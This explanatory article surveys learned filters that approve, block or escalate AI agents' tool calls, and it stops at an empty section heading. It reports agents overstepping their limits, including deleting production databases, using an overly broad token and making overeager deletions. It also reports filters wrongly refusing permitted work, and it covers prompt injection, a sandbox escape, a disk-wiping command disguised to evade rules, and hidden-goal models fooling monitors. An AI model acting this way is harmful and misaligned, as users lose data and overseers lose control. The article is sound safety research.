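# Learned filters for AI agent actions: stopping harmful actions while limiting false alarms

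## What is a learned action filter, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A learned action filter is a model that checks an action an AI agent is about to take and lets it run, stops it or refers it to a person. The filter is separate from the agent, which is an AI model that pursues a task by using tools, for instance to run commands or edit files. Three large developers have described such filters for their own products. Google announced one for its Chrome browser in December 2025 (Parker, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, 2025). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released one on 24 March 2026 as the "auto mode" of its coding agent Claude Code (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). OpenAI followed a month later with a filter for its coding agent Codex (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human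 oversight*, 2026).

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* illustrates the problem with a case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository, and it can exist on a programmer's own machine, on a server shared by a team, or on both. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete those. The user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic designed its filter to block this deletion because the request was vague and the loss would be permanent.

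The deletion command is an example of an action, which in this field means one tool call by an agent, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), a file change or a web request. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) formally defines an action as a record with seven fields: its type, the tool, a plain-language description, the parameters, the raw payload (such as the exact text of the command), a session identifier and the time. The software around the agent can hold this record back and inspect it before the action runs. This check matters because nobody can take back a deleted directory or a password sent to a stranger's server, whereas a chatbot can regenerate a bad sentence.

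### Approval, sandboxes and unchecked runs

Before filters, developers had three ways to deal with this risk. One was to ask a person before each action. When Anthropic launched auto mode, Claude Code still asked by default for approval of every file write and shell command, so users could not start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges. Users approve 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and many may no longer be reading them. People also look for ways around the prompts. In OpenAI's internal traffic, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had approved in advance any command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it writes.

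Another option is a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach. The agent can work inside it without asking for approval, but someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. A sandbox also doesn't evaluate what an action means. Yang gives the example of an agent that sends out a customer database over a connection the sandbox permits. Similarly, in the branch case, a programmer who wants the agent to upload work to the shared server has to give it access to that server, and the same access may let it delete things there. A sandbox can also fail to contain an agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that one of the company's internal models found a way past its sandbox.

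The remaining choice is to let the agent run unchecked. This takes no effort and is popular. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips permission prompts. Two incidents show what can go wrong when nothing outside the agent stands between it and a live system. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported from the social media posts of the user, Jason Lemkin. The agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval, but instructions in a prompt can't force an agent to comply. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. Techzine, drawing on the founder's account,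 reports that the agent was working in a staging environment (a test copy of the system), ran into a credentials problem, and tried to fix it with an access token that had far broader permissions than its purpose required. The deletion happened too fast for a person watching to step in. It took nine seconds, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

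### What a filter does with an action

A filter replaces the person who would otherwise approve the action. Yang formally defines it as a function that takes the session history and the proposed action and returns a verdict, a risk level, a degree of confidence and an explanation.

There are two reasons to use a separate model instead of having the agent check itself. First, Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers optimise the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. The reviewing model has a narrower job. Second, a separate model lets the designer choose what the filter sees. For example, Google's filter for Chrome receives only metadata about the proposed action, not the web page's raw content, so hostile text on the page cannot reach it directly.

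Flagging an action marks it as possibly harmful and can lead to several responses. One is blocking, which stops the action before it runs. In most current designs, the agent then receives some feedback and tries again. *OSGuard* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer's screen, using a general-purpose model with a written prompt as the filter. The filter labels each proposed action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. For the last two, it returns a short explanation, and the agent proposes another action from the same position. The run counts as a failure if the agent uses up its attempts without an approval. *StepGuard* (2026) tests a filter trained to judge single steps. Its feedback prompts the agent to reflect on what it tried but doesn't show it the filter's reasoning.

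Escalating an action means referring it to a human for a decision. Some systems do this immediately, and others only after blocking has failed to resolve the problem. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a check can pass a tool call, block it or return corrective feedback. A person receives an alert only after the agent has used up its retries, along with the full history and all the feedback so far. Similarly, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's documentation.

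A warning is milder because the action still runs. Yang's system has a separate verdict for warnings. Anthropic's filter uses them when an agent has handed part of its work to a helper agent. It reviews the helper's record at the end and, if something looks wrong, attaches a caution to the report without withholding it. A designer must also decide what happens when the filter breaks down. In that case, Yang's system refers the action to review, and Claude Code denies an action if its server returns no verdict.

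### Filters, monitors and rule lists

The mildest response is to let every action run and report afterwards. A system that does this is called a monitor. If it discovers the branch deletion an hour later, it can help the team recover and improve the next version of the agent, but unlike a filter, it can't prevent the deletion. For reversible actions, that may be good enough. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without consulting the filter, because version control keeps the earlier text and the user can review the changes later. A monitor also has more context, because it can read a whole trajectory, the full ordered record of an agent's actions and their results, while a filter has to decide on each step before knowing the next. Some systems combine the two. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model follows the trajectory as it grows and can pause the session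 so a user can review it.

Learned filters also differ from fixed rule lists, which software has used for decades. A rule might forbid every command that deletes a branch on the server. Such a rule is fast, easy to read, and gives the same answer each time, but it applies only to what is literally written. Yang shows how a command that erases a whole disk can get past a text pattern if the agent first stores the name of the delete program in a variable (`r=rm; $r -rf /`). A fixed rule also doesn't take the user's request into account, so it blocks deletions the user explicitly asked for along with unwanted ones.

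A learned filter uses a trained model's judgment in place of pattern matching. Developers may train the model on labelled actions, as with StepGuard, or give a general model written instructions, as in OSGuard and Claude Code. In the prompted systems people still write rules (Anthropic's filter has more than twenty default rules on what to block), but a model decides whether a rule fits the case and whether the user authorised the action. This makes the filter more flexible but less certain. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's filter into approving commands, and do not expect systems of this class to provide firm guarantees. According to Anthropic's documentation, its filter treats a user's message such as "don't push" as a boundary, but may lose that boundary if the software later condenses the conversation and drops the message. Anthropic tells users who need a hard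 guarantee to write a deny rule.

Products therefore combine fixed rules with learned filters. Claude Code applies the user's fixed rules first, then allows most read-only actions and edits in the working folder, and sends most of what remains to the learned filter. Chrome uses a model to vet each step, and also requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before it navigates to any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks.

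### Two kinds of error

A filter's decision has four possible outcomes. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the filter flags 200.

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action (100) | 80 caught | 20 missed |
| Harmless action (9,900) | 120 false alarms | 9,780 correctly allowed |

The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the filter lets through, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. Recall is the share it catches, here 80%, so recall and miss rate always add up to 100%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the filter flags, here 120 out of 9,900, or about 1.2%. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful, here 80 out of 200, or 40%.

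Precision and the false-alarm rate are easy to confuse, but a filter can have a low false-alarm rate and still have low precision. In this example, the filter wrongly flags only about one in eighty harmless actions, yet most of its flags are false. This happens because the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful before any filtering, is low. If only 10 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, a filter with the same recall and false-alarm rate would catch 8 of them and raise about 120 false alarms, so its precision would drop to roughly 6%.

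Lowering the miss rate usually raises the false-alarm rate, and vice versa. Consider a filter that gives every action a risk score and flags those above a threshold. In practice, no threshold separates harmful actions from harmless ones perfectly because their scores overlap. The same command can remove a branch at the user's request in one case and a colleague's work in another. In the example, a lower threshold might catch 95 of the 100 harmful actions but also flag 905 harmless ones. The miss rate would fall to 5%, but the false-alarm rate would rise to about 9% and precision would fall below 10%.

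Anthropic measured the same trade-off in a working product. Its filter begins with a quick yes-or-no check that is told to err towards blocking. Alone, this check flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees and missed 6.6% of a set of overeager actions from real sessions. A slower check then reasons through whatever the quick one flagged. With both in place, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%. Adding the slower check could not have lowered the miss rate, because it never sees the actions that the quick check let pass. The 17% is a rough figure, since the set had only 52 overeager actions and a single case moves the miss rate by about two percentage points.

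Extra information can reduce both missed harmful actions and false alarms by widening the gap between the scores of harmful and harmless actions. For example, before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether any exists and gives the filter the result. The remaining misses and false alarms tend to have different causes. In *StepGuard*, the false alarms came partly from giving too much weight to sensitive-sounding tools or suspicious context, while the misses included workflows that were dangerous only because of several steps combined.

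### Where harmful actions come from

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The most familiar in everyday coding is overeagerness: the agent understands the goal and tries to help, but goes beyond what the user authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as overeager if the user's prompt does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it also changes something or reads from a place declared sensitive in advance. An agent can therefore complete its task perfectly and still fail under this definition. In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth looks old but holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four agent products tested deleted the fifth file.

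Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, Qu and colleagues found overeager behaviour in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs with Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, depending on the product and the underlying model. With OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues, the range was 0.2% to 4.5%. On paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but did so in 17.1% of cases when that passage was removed. *SNARE* (2026), which generates scenarios to provoke this behaviour, found a rate of 19.51% across 10,000 runs. These figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work, because the researchers designed the scenarios to tempt the agents. They do show that agents can overstep without an attacker or a trick in the prompt.

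Harmful actions can also come from honest mistakes, when the agent misjudges how far an action reaches. It may mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or somebody else's branch for its own. In one case, a Claude Code user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.

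An outsider can also cause harm through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, a file or the output of a tool. The agent then follows those instructions instead of the user's. Parker calls this the main new threat to browsers with built-in agents. The instructions can be in something as ordinary as a product review, and they can lead the agent to make a payment or leak private data.

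Last, an agent might pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in its account of auto mode that it had not seen this in practice, and it tuned the filter to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes, for which it had real examples. A filter that judges actions can in principle stop a harmful one whatever the agent's motive, but only if the action looks harmful when it is reviewed. A model that hides its intentions has reason to make its harmful actions look harmless. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on Auto-review, OpenAI's filter, to stop such a model, because the model could word its request to seem innocent or do damage inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed.

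## How is a filter trained on human judgments?

The most direct method is to have a person watch an agent and stop its harmful actions, then train a model to copy the person's decisions. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this with agents learning to play Atari games. Filters for coding agents read text instead of screen images, and much of their training data now comes from other models. But as in the Atari experiment, harmful examples are still rare, and agents still get into situations that the training data didn't cover.

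### An early experiment with video games

The agents learned by reinforcement learning, which means trying moves and adjusting to the points they earn. Such an agent normally has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it, but Saunders and colleagues wanted agents that never made certain mistakes. Since nothing in an Atari game does real harm, they picked one outcome in each of three games to treat as a catastrophe. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level, which usually happens when the coyote catches the bird.

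For the first 4.5 hours of training, the game ran slowly and one of the researchers watched every frame. When the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher blocked the move and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The software stored each screen image, the proposed move, and whether the researcher had blocked it. The researchers then paused the game and trained an image classifier, called the Blocker, on this data to predict which moves the researcher would block. The Blocker replaced the researcher for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, with the game running at full speed.

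Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the overseer and then the Blocker, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the agent still died, but about once every 10,000 frames instead of once every 200.

Saunders and colleagues also tested agents that could cause catastrophes but received a large penalty for each one. None of these agents completely stopped causing them. In Pong, once an agent had learned to avoid a bad move, it no longer saw examples of it and gradually forgot to avoid it as training continued. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move kept varying between one in a billion and 30%. A filter therefore has to stay in place after the agent appears to have learned to avoid catastrophes.

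An early version of the Blocker failed badly in Road Runner. In this game, an agent can score more by dying at a particular moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where points come more easily. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. That position looked unlike the training images, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. The agent found this method by trying moves at random and being rewarded for those the Blocker didn't stop, not by planning to deceive the Blocker.

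The researchers rechecked the 20,000 training frames for wrong labels. Spending twenty minutes on corrections and then retraining cut the death rate by a factor of 20. A few mislabelled examples can matter a great deal when harmful examples are scarce.

The experiment was easier than most real tasks in one respect, because Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. The overseer therefore needed no skill at the game. A person who reviews an agent's database commands may have to understand what the database is for, and some harm comes from a decision made many steps earlier.

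### The cost of labelling

In a short conference version of *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) report that labelling for Space Invaders took 4 hours, against an estimated 125 hours to supervise the whole of training. The saving depends on how often the agent attempts something harmful while a person is watching. The 2017 paper gives a formula for the overseer's time:

C = t × ρ × N

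Here t is the time a person needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs to see. In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and 120 catastrophes were enough, so the labeling took a little over four hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with deadly ledges in many rooms, Saunders and colleagues estimated that the overseer would have to watch for at least a year. They concluded that their method would not scale to harder environments without new techniques.

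Robotics researchers also train on human interventions, but most of their systems still need a person to watch the robot and decide when to step in, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026). In that paper's system, a learned agent makes that decision and a person remains as a backup.

Collecting harmful examples is harder for coding agents. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and a reviewer needs ten seconds to judge each action. The reviewer would then need about 9,700 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work, to find 3,500 harmful examples, the number in StepGuard's training set. Even a large developer has few real cases. Anthropic collected its 52 overeager actions from sessions where an employee denied the action or somebody flagged it afterwards.

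### Generating and labelling trajectories

Developers can get around this shortage by having language models write the trajectories. *StepGuard*, published in August 2026, does this with a program called StepGen. StepGen picks a type of risk and between 8 and 15 tools, such as a mail program or a payment service. A language model, GLM-5.1, writes a scenario and a plan in which one action is the first unsafe one. The same model then plays both the agent and the software the agent uses, so no real system is involved.

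StepGen then returns to the point just before the unsafe action and produces two safe continuations. Suppose the agent has just read a web page with a planted instruction to email a file to a stranger. In the unsafe trajectory, it sends the file. In one safe version, it declines and usually stops there, and in the other, it points out the planted instruction and continues with the user's task. All three trajectories have the same history up to that point, so the filter can't learn to flag everything that follows a suspicious web page. StepGen also writes a separate, harmless trajectory that uses the same tools, because otherwise the filter might learn to treat the use of certain tools, such as a payment tool, as a sign of danger.

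GLM-5.1 labels every action as safe or unsafe and explains why. Fixed checks remove badly formed trajectories, and GLM-5.1 then grades the rest on six criteria, including whether the action marked as unsafe is the unsafe one. In one batch of 5,250 trajectory groups, 31% passed both stages. The strict grading probably removes many bad examples, but a model that misjudges some kind of harm could make the same mistake when writing, labeling and grading a scenario. Nobody directly audited the training labels, and *StepGuard* lists annotation errors among its limitations.

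The pool contains 10,815 records. Nearly 63% concern prompt injection through content that the agent reads, so the data contain more attacks than cases of unprompted overreach, which is more familiar in everyday coding. The final training set has 7,000 examples, half of them safe and half unsafe. The examples are also split evenly between judgments of a single step and judgments of a complete trajectory.

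### Fine-tuning and probes

Most trained filters start from an existing language model, which the developer fine-tunes, or trains further on labelled examples. An older example is Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023. According to Yang, it is a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2, fine-tuned to label prompts and responses against a list of safety categories. Llama Guard was built for conversations between people and chatbots, and its results on agent actions are uneven. A command that deletes a colleague's branch, for example, contains no offensive or dangerous text.

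StepGuard starts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general model with 4 billion parameters. In the first stage of training, it learns from 3,000 of the labelled examples. The researchers give each example and its label to GPT-5.4, a larger model from OpenAI, which writes an answer ending in that label. They discard any answer that contradicts the label. StepGuard learns to reproduce the remaining answers, which contain a short analysis, a verdict and the type of risk. This stage took about half an hour on four graphics processors, so the data is now the expensive part of building a filter.

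A probe is a much smaller classifier. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. A simple probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The developer trains the probe on labelled examples and leaves the language model unchanged. A probe adds very little computation because the model computes its activations anyway, but it requires access to the model's internals, which outside customers of a commercial model usually don't have. Claude Code uses what Anthropic calls a "prompt-injection probe" to scan the results of tool calls, though the company's description doesn't specify whether the probe uses activations.

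### Weighting the two kinds of error

During training, a loss function measures how wrong the classifier is, and the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce it. If harmful actions are rare, a classifier can reach a low average loss by treating nearly everything as harmless. Developers can correct for this by giving the two kinds of error different weights. The weighted loss for a classifier with two classes is:

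L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ w₁ yᵢ log pᵢ + w₀ (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

N is the number of labelled actions. For action i, yᵢ is 1 if the action is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and pᵢ is the classifier's predicted probability of harm. Only one of the two terms applies to each action. With both weights set to 1, a harmful action that the classifier rates at 10% adds about 2.3 to the sum, while one that it rates at 90% adds about 0.1. Setting w₁ to 10 multiplies both amounts by ten, so training puts more weight on avoiding misses.

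A common choice is to weight each class by N/(2n), where N is the total number of examples and n is the number in that class. With 100 harmful actions among 10,000, each harmful one gets a weight of 50 and each harmless one about 0.5, so both classes count equally overall. Saunders and colleagues weighted the classes this way for Space Invaders and Road Runner.

Weighting the loss has a similar effect to changing the threshold. If a classifier minimised the weighted loss perfectly and flagged everything it rated above 50%, it would flag every action whose true chance of harm is above w₀/(w₀ + w₁). With w₁ = 10 and w₀ = 1, this is 1/11, or about 9%. The developer could get the same decisions by training without weights and setting the threshold at 9%, which is also the right threshold for someone who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm. Real classifiers don't minimise the loss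 perfectly, and the weights also affect which patterns they learn, so developers often adjust both the weights and the threshold.

To choose a threshold, a developer runs the classifier on labelled actions that weren't in its training data and compares the misses and false alarms at different settings. Saunders and colleagues started with a very low threshold, which blocked many harmless moves, and were prepared to raise it until the agent could learn the game. In the first version of Yang's system, a language model judged every action, which raised the false-alarm rate from 2.3% to 9.0%. In the second version, the model can override the fixed rules only when its confidence passes a threshold. On a set of 630 actions, this cut the miss rate from 6.1% to 0.9% and left the false-alarm rate at 2.1%. The best threshold depended on which company's model he used.

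### How StepGuard balances safety and usefulness

StepGuard gives its verdict as a word, so there is no risk score to compare with a threshold. Its developers instead adjust the balance between false alarms and misses during training. After the first stage, the model was too cautious, with a false-alarm rate of about 31% on the benchmarks and a miss rate of about 9%. The second stage uses a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) on 4,000 more examples. The model writes eight answers for each example. An answer gets half a point for the correct verdict, and another half if it also gives the correct type of risk. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

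*StepGuard* adds two weights and calls the result Balance-GRPO. The first is the N/(2n) correction for class size, kept within fixed limits. The second depends on how accurate the model is at that point in training. If the target is equal accuracy on both classes, but the model judges 90% of harmful actions correctly and only 70% of harmless ones, examples of harmless actions count about 1.4 times as much in the next update. This extra weight shrinks as the gap closes.

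The researchers compared this method with simpler ones. One gave the model harmless and harmful examples at a ratio of 70 to 30. Another used fixed weights of 1.5 for harmless actions and 0.5 for harmful ones.

| Training method | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 30.7% | 8.9% | 79.7% |
| More harmless examples | 15.5% | 23.8% | 81.4% |
| GRPO | 24.7% | 11.7% | 81.5% |
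| GRPO with fixed weights | 14.6% | 22.5% | 81.8% |
| Balance-GRPO | 21.6% | 13.6% | 82.2% |

The last four methods have nearly the same overall accuracy. They differ mainly in how they trade missed harmful actions against false alarms, and which trade is better depends on how common harmful actions are. Among 10,000 actions of which 100 are harmful, Balance-GRPO would catch about nine more harmful actions than the fixed weights would, but it would also raise nearly 700 more false alarms. These numbers would be lower in real traffic, which contains far fewer difficult cases than a benchmark, but users still may not want equal accuracy on harmful and harmless actions.

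A small test on independent data is more encouraging. The researchers labelled 100 agent runs from an Nvidia dataset by hand, half of them harmful. Compared with plain GRPO, Balance-GRPO lowered the false-alarm rate from 32% to 24% and the miss rate from 18% to 12%, a difference of only seven runs in total.

Other comparisons tested the training data. Adding labels on unfinished trajectories in the first stage raised average accuracy on complete trajectories from 80.4% to 83.8%. Adding the harmless trajectories with the same tools raised the F1 score, which combines recall and precision, from 69.2 to 75.2 on one benchmark. These trajectories were meant to prevent false alarms on harmless uses of sensitive tools, but such uses still account for 44% of StepGuard's false alarms.

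### StepGuard's results

*StepGuard* reports accuracy on five benchmarks. Three ask for a verdict on a complete trajectory and two on a single proposed step.

| Benchmark | What the filter judges | StepGuard | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-4B before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | Trajectory | 71.2% | 65.9% | 57.0% |
| R-Judge | Trajectory | 89.2% | 91.8% | 70.0% |
| ASSE Security | Trajectory | 88.6% | 91.3% | 84.6% |
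| TS-Bench-Dojo | Step | 95.7% | 93.9% | 86.6% |
| TS-Bench-Harm | Step | 73.8% | 68.8% | 72.1% |

StepGuard is small enough to run cheaply, and its average accuracy matches GPT-5.4's on trajectories (83.0% each) and is higher on single steps (84.8% against 81.3%). But accuracy can be misleading when most examples are harmless. On TS-Bench-Dojo, a text-safety model scored 71% without catching any harmful actions.

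Training helped least on TS-Bench-Harm, where many harmful actions come from openly malicious requests. Such requests make up only about 2% of the pool that StepGuard's training data was drawn from. When the researchers added 1,000 examples of harmful intent, accuracy on this benchmark rose by 8.3 percentage points. The original training data had too few of these examples, and a better loss function would not have fixed that.

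The researchers also placed StepGuard between an agent and its tools on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks, such as email and banking, in which attackers plant instructions in the data. StepGuard reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed about as many of its ordinary tasks as before. Each check took 0.6 seconds, and checking took up about 7% of the total running time. On AgentDyn, which has longer and less predictable tasks, the share of successful attacks fell from 21.2% to 9.3%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 73.3% to 66.7%.

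StepGuard reduced the completion of harmless tasks much more on AgentHarm, where the user's own request may be malicious. The completion rate fell from 70.9% to 52.8%, while the score for harmful behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4. No filter in the comparison balanced the two well on this benchmark. One cut the harmful score to 1.3, but the agent then completed only 18.7% of the harmless tasks.

### Four routes for human judgment

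Filters differ in how much of the judging people do themselves. In the Atari experiment, people labelled the actions directly. Such labels reflect what a person would have done in that exact situation, but they are expensive, and two careful reviewers may disagree about the same action. Among deployed filters, Claude Code's is known to use some direct judgments, namely the 52 overeager actions. Anthropic used them to adjust and test the filter, but doesn't describe training the model's weights on them.

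People wrote StepGuard's list of risks, scoring criteria and definition of an unsafe action, and a model, GLM-5.1, applied them thousands of times to produce the labels. This is cheap, but the model's mistakes become training data. Yang measured the problem in the second version of his system, which stores a model's past verdicts and shows them to the model as precedents when similar actions come up. When the system stored every verdict, only 70% of the precedents were correct, and they improved accuracy by just 2 percentage points. When it stored only verdicts that a second model agreed with, 97% were correct and accuracy on the difficult cases rose from 70% to 84%. Agreement between models still can't replace a human check, because two models can make the same mistake.

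A third approach, used in Claude Code, skips the labels and gives a general model a written policy in its prompt. At launch, that model was Claude Sonnet 4.6. People can change such a filter by editing the policy. After outside testers found attacks that got past Claude Code's filter, Anthropic mainly gave it more information about the user's environment. Anthropic has also added explicit rules on where data may go. OpenAI's filter for Codex appears to use this approach too, since users can write their own policies for it, according to *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026), a developer's blog post.

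A written policy never covers everything, so the model also relies on what it learned earlier. Developers of general models usually train them on human feedback, for instance by having people compare two answers and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. These people may never have seen an agent's actions, but their views influence how any filter that uses such a model interprets words such as "destructive" or "authorised", including the filters in Claude Code and Codex. Further training can change these judgments drastically. In one comparison in *StepGuard*, Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught 22% of harmful actions and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. AgentDoG, an earlier filter that some of StepGuard's developers helped to fine-tune from the same model, caught 99% but also flagged 74% of the harmless actions.

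Strong general models differ much less from one another, at least in accuracy. Yang tested four, from two providers, mainly on attacks that fixed rules can't recognise. All four scored between 83.6% and 85.2%, compared with 48.1% for the rules.

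## How does a filter tell a harmful action from a harmless one that looks the same?

The wording of an action often isn't enough to determine whether it is harmful, so a filter has to check it against other information. For example, `git push origin --delete fix-login` deletes the branch `fix-login` from a shared server. This is routine if the user asked the agent to delete that branch, but it destroys a colleague's work if the branch is theirs and the user only asked for some tidying.

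Whether an action is harmful depends on what the user authorised, who owns the target, and whether anyone can undo the effect. Filters often treat ownership as a sign of permission. By default, Claude Code's filter lets the agent delete computing jobs that it started earlier in the same session. According to Anthropic's documentation on permission modes, the default rules also block the agent from deleting a lasting resource that it didn't create and the user didn't name. Reversibility affects how much damage a wrong guess can do. The command `git reset --hard` returns files to their last committed version, which is harmless if the folder has no uncommitted changes but erases a day's work if the user hasn't committed anything since morning.

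Authorisation matters most, because a user can ask for a permanent deletion and can have authority over things other people made. Qu and colleagues' definition of an overeager action also starts with authorisation.

### Changing only the permission

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested whether filters' decisions depend on authorisation. They wrote 50 scenarios, each built around one fixed operation, such as refunding a set amount to a set person. Each scenario has four versions, which differ only in the evidence of permission. For example, an employee might have an active right to issue refunds in one version but have had it withdrawn by a manager in another. The operation is permitted in two versions and forbidden in the other two, so a filter that always gives the same answer gets half of them wrong. Three security experts labelled the 200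 versions independently and agreed on 186.

Jing and colleagues ran eight filters on 160 of these versions. Qwen3Guard, which sorts text into fixed categories of unsafe content, approved all 80 permitted requests and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. It could not take a policy into account, and they included it to see how far content safety carries over to authorisation. Two other filters got all 160 right: Qwen3.5-27B, a general model with the policy in its prompt, and gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model made for applying written policies.

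A second test used 1,215 requests from public examples for two access-control programs. gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests. In one, an employee called Diana wanted to see an expense claim she had submitted. The policy gave her access indirectly, through her role as the submitter, and the filter did not recognize this. Qwen3.5-27B made only 11 mistakes across all 1,215 requests.

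A strong model can therefore judge permission well when it has a written policy and written evidence. A filter for a coding agent rarely has either, and usually has to work out what the user permitted from a few casual sentences.

### Which actions reach the filter

Anthropic divides tool calls in auto mode into three tiers. The first covers read-only tools and actions that the user's rules allow, and the second covers file edits inside the project folder. The filter reviews only the third, which includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and file operations elsewhere on the machine.

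In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside any user rule that approves a whole class of commands, such as anything that starts with "python", because the commands most capable of doing damage would otherwise bypass the filter. Narrow rules, such as one that lets the agent run the project's tests, stay in force. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, even a narrow rule can let through a command with a destructive argument. Users can turn on a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the filter, but each command then has to wait for a decision.

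The exemption for file edits also lets unsafe actions through. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services and remove stored files. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were edits in the project folder, so the filter never reviewed them, and 51 of those edits were unsafe. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it sometimes opened the file that listed the jobs and removed the entry. It was using the tool it had, not trying to evade the filter. Version control keeps the earlier text, but that helps less when the file controls a running system. The filter does review edits to certain protected paths.

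### A quick check and a slower one

The filter's quick first check and the slower check that follows a flag use the same model and the same prompt, except for the final instruction. In the first check, the instruction is to err towards blocking and to answer yes or no without reasoning. In the second, it is to reason carefully before deciding.

This arrangement saves time and money because most actions pass the first stage and skip the written reasoning, which is the expensive part. Repeating the prompt in the second stage adds little computation because the server can reuse nearly all of its work from the first.

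The filter blocks an action only if both stages flag it, which is why Anthropic tuned the first stage to flag so much.

Other designs run an action only if two reviewers both approve it. The second reviewer can only turn approvals into rejections, so it may reduce misses but may also add false alarms. Jing and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B alone wrongly approved one of 448 forbidden requests. Adding gpt-oss-safeguard as a second reviewer removed that error, but the pair also rejected 171 permitted requests that Qwen3.5-27B had approved.

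### Block rules, exceptions and intent

The filter's prompt has a fixed part that tells the model how to interpret an action and the user's authorisation. Anthropic wants the model to judge an action by what it would do, whatever form it takes. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the filter should judge the script's contents. If the agent joins several commands, the filter should treat them as one action.

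Other parts of the prompt hold a policy that users can change. One part defines what counts as inside the user's environment. By default, this covers little more than the current repository and its configured servers, so the filter treats a company's other repositories and storage as external until someone lists them. The rest of the policy contains the block rules and their exceptions.

The model applies the policy in a set order:

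1. It looks for a block rule that matches the action. The default rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work.
2. It looks for an exception. The defaults are narrow, such as installing software packages that the project already lists among its requirements.
3. It checks whether the user asked for this particular action. A clear request can override a block rule.

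According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a request is clear only if the user's message directly and specifically describes the action the agent is about to take. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server, but "force-push this branch" does. The filter should treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. Anything the agent decides to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it.

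### The branch deletion, step by step

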